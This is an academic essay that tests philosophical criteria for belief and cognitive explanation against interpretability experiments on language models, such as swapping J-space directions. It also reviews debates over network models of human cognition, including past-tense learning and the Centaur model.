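Coherence is harder to satisfy than it sounds. An earlier study by Levinstein and Herrmann, *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models* (2023), tested probes that other researchers had trained to tell true sentences from false ones. The probes did much worse on sentences containing "not". A probe that marks both "Paris is in France" and "Paris is not in France" as true may be detecting only that "Paris" and "France" often appear together.

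None of the four standards requires awareness or report. A state could meet them all and still be subdoxastic by Stich's definition, if the model used it reliably but could never report it. The standards are therefore best read as standards for something that plays part of the role of belief. Leaving out awareness makes them easier to apply to language models, since nobody knows how to test whether a language model is aware.

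### Swapping a word inside a language model

Report was the starting point for a larger study, by researchers at Anthropic. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for states that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They did most of the work on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their method, called the Jacobian lens, works as follows:

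1. Take 1,000 texts and calculate how a small change to the activations in one layer would change the model's final layer, both at the same word and at later ones.
2. Average the results over words and texts, which removes effects that depend on one particular context.
3. Combine the average with the model's own way of turning its final layer into words. This gives every word in its vocabulary a direction in the activations of the chosen layer.

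About 25 of these directions are typically active at once, in layers from about a third of the way through the model to shortly before its output. Together they account for less than a tenth of the variation in the activations. The researchers call the combinations of a few such directions the J-space.

When they asked the model to think of a sport and name it, the direction for "soccer" was active, and the model answered "Soccer". They then swapped the amounts of "soccer" and "rugby" in the activations, leaving everything else unchanged, and the model answered "Rugby".

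By itself, this result isn't surprising, because the method selects directions for their effect on words. The researchers therefore also derived a direction for each concept from the model's activations after asking it to talk about that concept. They split each direction into a part inside the J-space, which made up only 6–7% of its variance, and the rest. When they swapped the part inside, the new word was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials. Swapping the rest at the same strength had this effect in 5% of trials, and in none once they held the J-space at its original values. These results bear on the reporting part of Stich's test. They show which states control what the model says, but not whether the model is aware of them.

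Other experiments concern inference. To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the model has to represent a spider without naming it. When the researchers replaced the representation of "spider" with that of "ant", the answer changed from 8 to 6. Across 50 prompts of this kind, such swaps produced the predicted answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and 54% in a smaller model, Haiku 4.5.

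Swapping the animals took effect at an earlier depth than swapping the answers. This suggests that the direction for "spider" doesn't simply contain some of the direction for "8", since in that case both swaps should take effect at the same depth. *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects replies from outside researchers whom Anthropic invited to comment on the study. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, says he replicated the core claims on another model, Qwen 3.6 27B. For some prompts, though, he found the two kinds of swap about equally effective, so comparing them may not always rule out this alternative explanation.

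To count as a belief on Stich's test, a state should also be available for many different inferences. Gurnee and colleagues made the same swap, such as France for China, in prompts about a country's capital, language and continent. They tested 16 questions about countries, months, animals and numbers. The predicted answer ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, or in 101 when they doubled the strength of the swap. The swaps worked best for countries and worst for numbers. So some of these states are available for several kinds of inference, but the overall success rate is too low to support a general claim about all the model's representations.

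### A count that the model can use but not report

The most useful case for Stich's distinction is line length. Sonnet 4.5 can continue a passage and break lines at about the right column, so it must track how many characters it has written. No numbers appear in the J-space while it does this. When the researchers applied a swap that would turn any count in the forties into one in the sixties, the line breaks did not move.

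They then asked the model how long the line was. Numbers now appeared in the J-space, and the model answered "46". The same swap changed the answer to "65". When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the swap changed the answer from "F" to "S". Across 11 passages, the swap reliably changed the answers to both questions but not the line breaks.

During ordinary writing, then, the count seems to be subdoxastic, because it guides behaviour but is cut off from report and from other inferences. It differs from the grammatical rule in Stich's example because asking the model a question is enough to make the information available. The same state may not have become more like a belief, though, since the model may produce a new version of the count to answer the question. In that case the original state would remain subdoxastic throughout, and a second state with the same content would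 be more like a belief.

The question's effect also bears on Pylyshyn's test, because it shows that the task can change what enters the J-space. In another experiment, the researchers asked the model to work out 3² − 2 while copying a sentence about a painting. "Nine" and then "seven" appeared in the J-space, though neither appeared in the output. A concept appeared there most when they told a model to concentrate on it, less when they told the model to ignore it, and least when they didn't mention it.

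These are sensible responses to instructions, and the researchers report that similar instructions didn't alter the representation of the text outside the J-space. So the model's states seem to be divided into penetrable and impenetrable ones. But Pylyshyn could reply, as he did about the Necker cube, that the instructions only redirect attention. A closer parallel to the Müller-Lyer illusion would be to give the model a false belief about the text, such as that every line has 60 characters, and check whether the count that controls its line breaks changes.

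Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache had suggested a test of deliberate control. Their commentary describes a passage that mentions croissants, the Louvre and a famous iron tower. The researchers asked the model to name either the country it implied or a different one. Removing "France" from the earlier layers of the J-space hardly affected how well the model named the country, but when the task was to avoid naming France, the model failed about five times as often. A state that the model needs only when it has to avoid the obvious answer is more like the states we usually attribute to a person than like a reflex.

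The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-space directions at every word, except those for words the model was about to say. At the strongest setting, the model's accuracy on questions like the one about the spider fell almost to zero. It could still classify the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but it got much worse at translation and at writing sonnets. The researchers suggest we could define an automatic process in a language model as one that doesn't need the J-space. But under that definition, the claim that automatic processes bypass the J-space would be true whatever the experiments found. To test the claim, someone needs to say in advance which tasks are automatic, and the researchers acknowledge they can't yet do this for an arbitrary task.

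### Access and experience

The results so far all concern function. Gurnee and colleagues compare the J-space to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists think explains how information becomes conscious. On this theory, many specialised processes in the brain work without awareness, and information becomes conscious when a shared workspace makes it available to all of them. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a companion post, contrasts a deliberate plan about where to go shopping with the control of one's breathing.

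In 1995 the philosopher Ned Block called this kind of availability "access consciousness" and distinguished it from "phenomenal consciousness," which is what it feels like to be in a state. The study makes claims about access and takes no position on whether it feels like anything to be a language model.

In one of its experiments, the researchers removed the strongest directions from some layers of the J-space, and the model's descriptions of its own stream of consciousness became detached and mechanical. Changes of the same size in other directions had little effect. The removal had the same effect when the model described how a person would feel on opening a letter from someone they hadn't heard from in years. The J-space therefore seems to support rich writing about experience in general, whether the model's or anyone else's. The result doesn't establish whether the model has experiences.

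The commentators disagree about how much access matters to consciousness. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the workspace theory, think that consciousness consists in this kind of access, so they count the findings as evidence of some of its ingredients. But they urge caution about comparisons with people, because the model has no body and no lasting memory of events. Patrick Butlin, Derek Shiller, Dillon Plunkett and Robert Long treat phenomenal consciousness as a separate question, about which they are very uncertain. They also doubt that the study has established a single workspace, because the method picks out states that affect later words, and such states could have wide effects through many unrelated mechanisms.

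More experiments of this kind wouldn't settle the disagreement about experience, because it depends on which theory of consciousness is true. In *From cacophony to hierarchy*, Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026) combined evidence about a system's organisation with different degrees of confidence in the competing theories. For current language models, the resulting probability of consciousness ranged from below 0.01 to about 0.8. The researchers warn that this range shows how sensitive the result is to assumptions and is not an estimate.

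### What the model takes the language to be

We can apply the functional tests together to a state from another of Gurnee and colleagues' experiments. Sonnet 4.5 read a Spanish passage that didn't name its language, and "Spanish" appeared in the J-space. The researchers swapped it for "French". The model then identified the passage as French, named Victor Hugo when asked for an author who wrote in that language, and gave "Bonjour" as that language's word for "hello". But it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to, and still detected an inserted French sentence. The researchers found the same pattern across eight passages.

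After the swap, there's no simple answer to which language the model believes the passage is in. It answers questions as if the passage were in French but continues it as if it were in Spanish. The researchers created this conflict artificially, but it shows that at least two states carry information about the language and affect different behaviour. It seems best to call the J-space state near-psychological, because it affects report and inference much as a belief would but doesn't influence the model's own writing.

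| Criterion | Evidence about the J-space state "Spanish" | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Functionally real | Swapping it changes answers about the language, but not the continuation | Yes, for answering questions |
| Dennett: explains what the whole system does | It explains why the model names a Spanish-language author, but whether a model acts for reasons is disputed | Unclear |
| Stich: awareness | The model reports the language, and the report follows the swap | Passes for report; awareness untested |
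| Stich: inference | Answers about authors, greetings and currencies follow the swap | Largely passes |
| Pylyshyn: penetrability | Nobody gave the model a false belief about the language to see whether the state changed | Untested |
| Smolensky: consciously used concept | People use the concept "Spanish" when they think about the task | Passes |
| Rupert: role in a mixed model | A good model would include this state alongside whatever controls the continuation | Useful, with no need for a personal level |
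| Ramsey, Stich and Garon: separate cause | The swap changes the language and leaves the rest of the activation alone | Passes as an active state; stored knowledge untested |
| Herrmann and Levinstein: accuracy | The state named the right language in the passages tested | Passes, on eight passages |
| Herrmann and Levinstein: coherence | After the swap, the answers agree with one another but conflict with the continuation | Partly passes |
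| Herrmann and Levinstein: uniformity | The same kind of swap works well for countries but poorly for numbers | Partly passes |
| Herrmann and Levinstein: use | The model uses the state to answer questions about the language | Passes for those tasks |
| Phenomenal experience | None of the interventions measures it | No judgement |

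## Judging a model offered as an account of the human mind

When researchers swap "Spanish" for "French" inside a language model, they learn something about the model, but they learn about people only if people have a corresponding state. The model and people giving the same answers can't show that they do, since the BOTH and ANY networks gave the same answers with different parts. Philosophers of language discussed this problem in the 1980s using an imaginary language so small that one could list all its sentences.

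### A hundred states or twenty

In *Semantic Theory and Tacit Knowledge* (1981), Gareth Evans imagined a language with ten names and ten predicates. Each of its 100 sentences joins a name to a predicate, as in "John is bald". A list theory of this language states the meaning of each sentence separately. A word theory states what each name refers to and what each predicate is true of, and adds a rule for combining them. The two theories give every sentence the same meaning, so both fit a speaker who understands all 100.

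Wright (1986), in *How Can the Theory of Meaning be a Philosophical Project?*, explains how Evans told the list theory and the word theory apart. Evans took each as a claim about the states that cause a speaker's responses. The speaker has 100 separate states if the list theory is right, but only 20, one for each word, if the word theory is. In the second case, each sentence involves two states, and each state is involved in ten sentences.

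These claims lead to different predictions about learning. Suppose a learner hears ten sentences that pair each name with a different predicate. A learner with a state for each word has now met all 20 words and should understand the other 90 sentences without having heard them before, while a learner with a state for each sentence should understand only the ten they heard.

They also lead to different predictions about which sentences a speaker would lose after damage. Damage to the state for "John" should remove all ten sentences containing that word, and damage to the states for both "John" and "bald" should remove 19, since one sentence contains both words. If the speaker instead had 100 separate states, one for each sentence, and ten failed at random, the odds against all ten sentences sharing a word would be about 870 billion to one.

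But damage can follow a pattern. *Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* (2020) recounts a case Martin Davies invented in 1987. A speaker stores 100 sentence meanings separately in a ten-by-ten grid of memory cells, and the nutrients that keep the cells alive arrive by row and by column. If the supply to one row fails, the speaker loses every sentence containing one name, as if there had been a single state for that name, even though the supply has nothing to do with what the name means.

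Davies therefore also looked at how speakers revise what they know. Suppose the speaker discovers that "John" refers to a different man. If the speaker has one state for the name, a single change should alter how they understand all ten sentences. In the grid, rewriting the cell for "John is bald" would leave the other nine cells unchanged.

*Tacit knowledge of theories of meaning?* objects that revision might have its own equivalent of the nutrients, such as a mechanism that copies any change in one cell to the rest of its row. But all ten sentences would share that mechanism, and it would respond to what the name means, so the speaker would then be more like someone with a state for each word. The example therefore doesn't seem to refute Davies's test.

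Wright's objection is harder to answer. Someone could accept all the evidence about learning and loss, keep the list theory, and add that a single physical state is involved in every response to a sentence containing "John". They could do this without saying that the state is about John. A survey chapter, *Tacit Knowledge* (1997), replies that Wright's own alternative presupposes the Evans–Davies account, but this reply doesn't explain where the state's content comes from. Patterns of learning, loss and revision can show that a speaker has a part shared by ten sentences, which is a claim about the part's function.

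Evans himself denied that such states were beliefs, because they are cut off from the rest of a person's thinking, like the grammatical rule in Stich's example. Someone who believes that a food is poisonous may avoid it, hide it from children or serve it to an enemy, but the state for "John" is used only to understand sentences.

Davies doubted that a network with distributed representations could pass his test. In such a network, the pattern for a word varies with its context, as Smolensky's coffee pattern did, so no fixed property of the input would set off the same process every time. Budding (2025) replies in *What Do Large Language Models Know?* that language models give similar inputs nearby patterns, which may be enough to send them through the same process. The evidence is the experiment that edited where a model located the Eiffel Tower, in which the change carried over to paraphrases.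 If a network had memorised each sentence separately, an edit would change only one answer.

This is a reasonable way to detect memorised sentences, and Budding calls the evidence preliminary. But nearness is a matter of degree, so a network could fall anywhere between 100 separate states and 20 shared ones. To find out where people fall, we'd still have to study how people learn, forget and change their minds.

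### The same steps at the same cost

Zenon Pylyshyn asked for more than matching answers in *Computation and Cognition* (1984). He called a model strongly equivalent to a person if it goes through the same steps, built from the same basic operations. Nobody can watch a person's mental steps, so he relied partly on their cost, much as one could tell the two ways of sorting a list apart by timing them. (He used cognitive penetrability to help decide which operations were basic.)

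In Saul Sternberg's *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory* (1966), people memorised up to six digits, then saw one digit and said whether it had been in the list. Each extra digit in the list made their answers about 38 milliseconds slower. At least three programs would give the same answers as these people, but they would take different amounts of time.

| Program | Extra time per digit when the answer is "yes" | Extra time per digit when the answer is "no" |
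|---|---|---|
| Look the digit up directly | 0 ms | 0 ms |
| Compare the digits one by one and stop at a match | 19 ms | 38 ms |
| Compare every digit, then answer | 38 ms | 38 ms |

The program that stops at a match has to check only about half the list when the digit is there, so each added digit should delay its "yes" half as much as its "no". People took an extra 38 milliseconds per digit for both answers, which fits the program that always finishes the list. Response times can rule out some models, but they don't always leave only one. The psychologist James Townsend later showed that comparing all the digits at once could produce the same times if each comparison slows down when there are more digits.

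A modeller also has to say which measures of processing time belong to the theory. Weiskopf, in *The explanatory autonomy of cognitive models*, notes that neural network models assume many units work in parallel, although researchers almost always simulate them on serial computers. The time a simulation takes is therefore not a prediction about people, but the number of cycles a network needs to settle might be, if its designers say so in advance.

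### A past tense without a rule

The longest argument over whether a network has the same parts as the human mind has been about English verbs. In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), Rumelhart and McClelland described a network that turned the sound of a verb into the sound of its past tense. The network went through a stage of producing "goed" although it contained no rule. It had 460 input units, 460 output units and no hidden units. Each input was connected to each output by a weight, for a total of 211,600 weights.

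The network had to represent the order of sounds, since "pat" and "tap" contain the same ones. The researchers coded each sound together with its neighbours, so "came" became three overlapping triples: start-k-a, k-a-m and a-m-end. The units stood for triples of phonetic features, such as a vowel between two consonants, rather than exact sounds. Verbs that sounded alike therefore turned on many of the same units, and what the network learned about one affected how it handled the others.

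Training began with ten common verbs, eight of them irregular. After ten passes through these, the researchers added 410 more verbs, 334 of them regular. This caused the network to make errors like "goed", which slowly declined over another 190 passes. When the researchers tested the network on 86 verbs not seen in training, it got roughly nine out of ten output features right.

Steven Pinker and Alan Prince's detailed critique, *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), showed that the model could score well on features and still give bad answers. The network got about a third of the new regular verbs wrong or gave no answer. For the past tense of "mail", it produced something like "membled".

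They also objected to the triples. Oykangand, an Australian language, has the words "algal" and "algalgal", which break up into the same set of triples, so the network would represent them identically. It would also give "ring" and "wring" the same past tense, because its only input was the sound of a verb, though the correct forms are "rang" and "wrung". And it could have learned to reverse all the sounds in a verb about as easily as to add an ending, though no known language forms its past tense by reversing sounds.

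Pinker and Prince's most important criticism of the claim about children concerned the timing of the errors. The network started to make mistakes when the researchers added 410 verbs at once, which raised the share of regular verbs from 20% to 80%. Pinker and Prince found no such jump in records of children's speech. So the network went through the same sequence as children, but possibly for a reason that doesn't apply to them.

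Most of these faults are specific to one network. Later modellers added hidden units, introduced verbs gradually and gave networks information about meaning, which can separate "ring" from "wring". In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory* (2018), Christo Kirov and Ryan Cotterell used networks that read and write a word one sound at a time, without triples. These networks learned nearly all the verbs in their training data and did very well on new regular ones.

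Kirov and Cotterell also reported that their network handled invented verbs in a similar way to people. Maria Corkery, Yevgen Matusevych and Sharon Goldwater checked this in *Are We There Yet?* (2019) by training the network repeatedly from different random starting weights. How closely it matched people's judgements varied a good deal from run to run, and even the combined runs matched them less well than an older rule-based model did. So the newer networks overcame the complaint about wrong outputs, but this didn't establish that they inflect verbs the way people do.

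Pinker's own theory combines a rule for regular verbs with a network-like associative memory for irregular ones. *A Neural Dissociation within Language* (Michael Ullman and colleagues, 1997) supports this division with evidence from brain damage. It found that patients with Alzheimer's disease had more trouble with irregular verbs, and patients with Parkinson's disease with regular ones. By Evans's reasoning, if people can lose one ability and keep the other, they probably have separate parts for them.

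But Marc Joanisse and Mark Seidenberg, in *Impairments in Verb Morphology after Brain Injury* (1999), got a similar split from a single network with no rule. Some of its units were for sound and others for meaning. Damage to the meaning units mainly harmed irregular verbs, and damage to the sound units mainly harmed invented verbs, which have no meaning for the network to use. This is close to a real version of Davies's grid. The pattern of loss followed the network's division between sound and meaning, rather than a division between rules and exceptions.

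The rule "add -ed" might therefore be only a summary of what speakers do. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge of Language* compares such a speaker to a cyclist turning a corner, whose movements fit equations the cyclist doesn't need to know.

Invented verbs can test whether people have one rule that applies to any verb without a stored exception. If they do, the rule should work equally well for verbs that sound like nothing they know. Sandeep Prasada and Pinker (1993), in *Generalisation of Regular and Irregular Morphological Patterns*, found that people readily added "-ed" even to strange verbs such as "ploamph", which counts in favour of a rule. But Adam Albright and Bruce Hayes, in *Rules vs. Analogy in English Past Tenses* (2003), found that people rated the regular past tense of an invented verb higher when English verbs with similar endings are nearly always regular.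 A single rule that ignores how the verb sounds would not produce that preference.

Albright and Hayes explained it with many rules, some for all verbs and others only for verbs with particular endings. Their rule-based model later outperformed the networks on invented verbs. So the evidence doesn't favour networks over rules in general, but it does suggest that "add -ed", as a single rule for every verb, is a very good summary of adult English and probably not the whole mechanism.

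Griffiths and colleagues propose keeping both symbolic systems and neural networks, as descriptions at different levels. Symbolic systems would describe the problem people solve (Marr's computational level), and networks would describe how people solve it. On this view, a grammar can correctly describe what a child has to learn even if nothing in the child's head resembles a written rule.

Griffiths and colleagues support the proposal with evidence that networks can now do things that once seemed to require symbols. In one study, about 67% of the sentences GPT-2 generated had a grammatical structure that appeared nowhere in its training data. Networks trained on many small tasks that require combining familiar parts are more relevant to the human mind. People don't always combine parts as a strict rule would, and Griffiths and colleagues report that these networks capture people's varied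 answers better than purely symbolic models do.

The networks learned from data that symbolic systems had generated, and the proposal depends on this because the symbols describe the task and its data. The proposal doesn't settle how a person does the task, since someone could carry out "add -ed" with weights or with a stored rule. Language models also train on trillions of words, while estimates for a human learner range from 10 million to 100 million. Two systems could still learn the same mechanism from such different amounts of data, but the difference gives us less reason to assume they have.

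### Centaur and ten million choices

A recent project tried to model much more of human behaviour at once. Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, collected 160 psychology experiments in which about 60,000 people had made more than ten million choices. They rewrote each experiment as text, including the instructions, what the person saw and what the person chose. Then they trained Llama 3.1, a language model with 70 billion weights, to predict the choices. They kept the original weights fixed and trained only a set of added weights, about 0.15% as many as the original. They called the result Centaur.

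Centaur's developers tested it on people whose data they had held back from training. The score was the average of −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, so lower is better. Centaur scored 0.44, models that psychologists had designed for the particular tasks scored 0.56, and the original Llama scored 0.58. These scores correspond to typical probabilities for the actual choice of about 64% for Centaur, 57% for the specialised models and 56% for Llama.

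Centaur beat the specialised models in all but one of the experiments compared. It also did well when the researchers changed a task's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, when they added a third option to a task with two, and on a kind of logic problem that wasn't in its training data.

The researchers also claimed that Centaur had become more like the brain. Its internal activations predicted brain scans of people making choices or reading sentences better than the original Llama's did. This improvement is interesting because Centaur was not trained on brain data. But the predictions came from regression, which finds the weighted sum of the model's activations that best fits the scans. Like a probe, regression can show that two systems carry some of the same information without showing that they use it in the same way. If both track recent rewards, for example, regression may predict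 one system's activity from the other's even though they compute their choices differently.

Critics tested whether Centaur's predictions came from anything like human thought. Jeffrey Bowers and colleagues, in *Centaur: A Model without a Theory* (2025), found that it could repeat back as many as 256 digits in a test of short-term memory, where people usually manage about seven. The model fails strong equivalence because it lacks the limits that make human memory what it is. This result undermines the claim in the original paper's title to "capture" cognition, though it doesn't contradict the prediction scores.

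Wei Liu and Nai Ding, in *Can Centaur Truly Simulate Human Cognition?* (2025), changed the text of four tasks. They removed the instructions in one version, removed the task description as well in another, leaving little except the earlier choices, and in a third told the model always to answer "J". Centaur did best with the original text, so it was making some use of the task. But in several of the altered versions it still predicted people's choices better than the specialised models did. Someone who understood the instruction always to answer "J" would have predicted those choices much less accurately.

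A made-up task shows how this could happen. Suppose people choose repeatedly between two slot machines and pick the same one as last time on 90% of turns. A model that contains no information about slot machines, and only assigns a probability of 0.9 to the previous choice, would score about 0.33 on the researchers' measure. That is a good score, but the model doesn't explain why people stay or switch.

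The weakness would show up if the model had to play by itself, without a real person's earlier choices as input. It would stay with a machine for about ten turns on average, whether or not the machine paid out. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025), by Sabrina Namazova and colleagues, tested Centaur in this way and found that it predicted people's next choices well, but that the behaviour it generated by itself differed systematically from theirs.

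So Centaur is best seen as a strong predictor whose internal parts are mostly unexplained. It can still be useful to psychologists. If a specialised model predicts much worse than Centaur, it has probably missed a regularity in the data, which researchers can then look for. To support the claim that Centaur's parts are also parts of the mind, researchers would have to find those parts and show that changing them has the same effects as a comparable change in people.

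### What unit 123 is for

Long before Centaur, Christopher Green thought that connectionist models faced this problem. In *Are Connectionist Models Theories of Cognition?*, he argues that each entity in a good theory has a particular job. Each of Mendel's genes accounted for a trait. A symbolic model of grammar has a rule for attaching nouns because the nouns wouldn't attach without it. But a network's "unit 123" is probably there for no particular reason, and the network would probably work about as well without it.

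Green imagines a historian who simulates revolutions with a network. The inputs describe economies and public morale, the outputs describe what happened, and 72 hidden units "represent the situation" between them. The simulation works very well, but the historian can't conclude that revolutions involve 72 of anything, and Green thinks the historian has learned very little.

Green considers the reply that units stand for neurons. Most connectionists didn't want to commit to this, and Francis Crick and Chiiko Asanuma had listed several ways the two differ. For instance, a typical unit excites some units and inhibits others, but few neurons in mammals do both. He would accept networks as theories of the brain if modellers used only features that real neurons have.

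He also considers a comparison with atoms, since physicists accepted that there were millions of them before knowing much about them. He isn't convinced, because atoms are ordinary material things that we'd see if we could look closely enough at an object. We can't find units in a belief or a memory by looking more closely at it in a comparable way.

A better reply is that units don't have to be the parts the theory is about. The theory of gases doesn't depend on how many molecules are in the box. Joanisse and Seidenberg's explanation of brain damage depends on the division between units for sound and units for meaning, and it would be the same theory with 10% more units. Damage to either group has a specific effect, which is what Green asks of a theoretical entity. He would probably have to accept this case, since he allows that a simulation can add to our knowledge if we can interpret what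 happens inside it.

His charge is therefore fair against a network that nobody has interpreted, and Centaur is largely uninterpreted. He also suspects that networks succeed partly because they have so many adjustable parameters. The 1986 verb network had about 500 weights for every verb it trained on, so fitting those verbs was not impressive by itself. Testing it on new verbs was a partial safeguard, and Pinker and Prince found many of its errors in those tests.

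### Whether the parts must be in the brain

Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver argued in *Integrating Psychology and Neuroscience* (2011) that psychological models are sketches of mechanisms. A diagram with a box for short-term memory explains something only to the extent that the box corresponds to parts of the brain, and neuroscientists complete the explanation by describing those parts in detail. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience* (2011), David Kaplan and Craver required that a model's variables correspond to components, activities or other features of the mechanism, and that the dependencies between variables correspond to causal relations. By this standard, a model that only predicts choices doesn't explain them, just as a barometer predicts storms without explaining them.

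Weiskopf defends the independence of psychology in two respects. Psychologists may divide the mind into parts that don't match the parts in a neuroscientist's model, and a psychological model can explain psychological facts on its own. He agrees that explanations have to capture real causes, but denies that this always means describing a physical mechanism.

One of his examples is Amos Tversky's rule for how similar two things seem:

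similarity of a to b = α × (features they share) − β × (features only a has) − γ × (features only b has)

Suppose a little-known country and a famous one share four features, and the little-known one has three more of its own while the famous one has six. If α is 1, β is 0.5 and γ is 0.2, the little-known country's similarity to the famous one is 4 − 1.5 − 1.2 = 1.3. The famous country's similarity to the little-known one is 4 − 3 − 0.6 = 0.4. Tversky found this kind of asymmetry when people judged North Korea to be more similar to China than China was to North Korea.

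The equation might only summarise these ratings, but Weiskopf points out that we can also read it as a causal process in which the mind makes three comparisons and combines the results. An experimenter could test this by telling people about another feature that both countries share, which should raise both ratings by 1. A new feature that belongs only to the little-known country should lower the rating of its similarity to the famous one by 0.5, and the reverse rating by only 0.2. If ratings keep changing as predicted, we've learned something about what controls them, even without finding the comparisons in the brain.

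Weiskopf seems right that the parts of a good model don't need separate places in the brain. In the network that added three numbers, the first sum had no unit of its own, but swapping it still had the effect that the algorithm predicted. A mechanist could accept this too, since Kaplan and Craver's wording doesn't require a component to occupy one spot. But a mechanist can't accept that a model explains when its parts correspond to nothing in the mechanism.

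The mechanists have the stronger argument on that point if the model is meant to describe the steps the mind takes. Suppose neuroscientists found that people rate the similarity of two countries by recalling how often they have heard them mentioned together, and never compare their features. Tversky's equation might still predict the ratings, but nobody would be making the three comparisons it describes. A psychologist can use the equation to explain why a new shared feature raises the ratings without waiting for neuroscience, but has to give up the causal reading if the brain turns out to work in a way that is incompatible with it.
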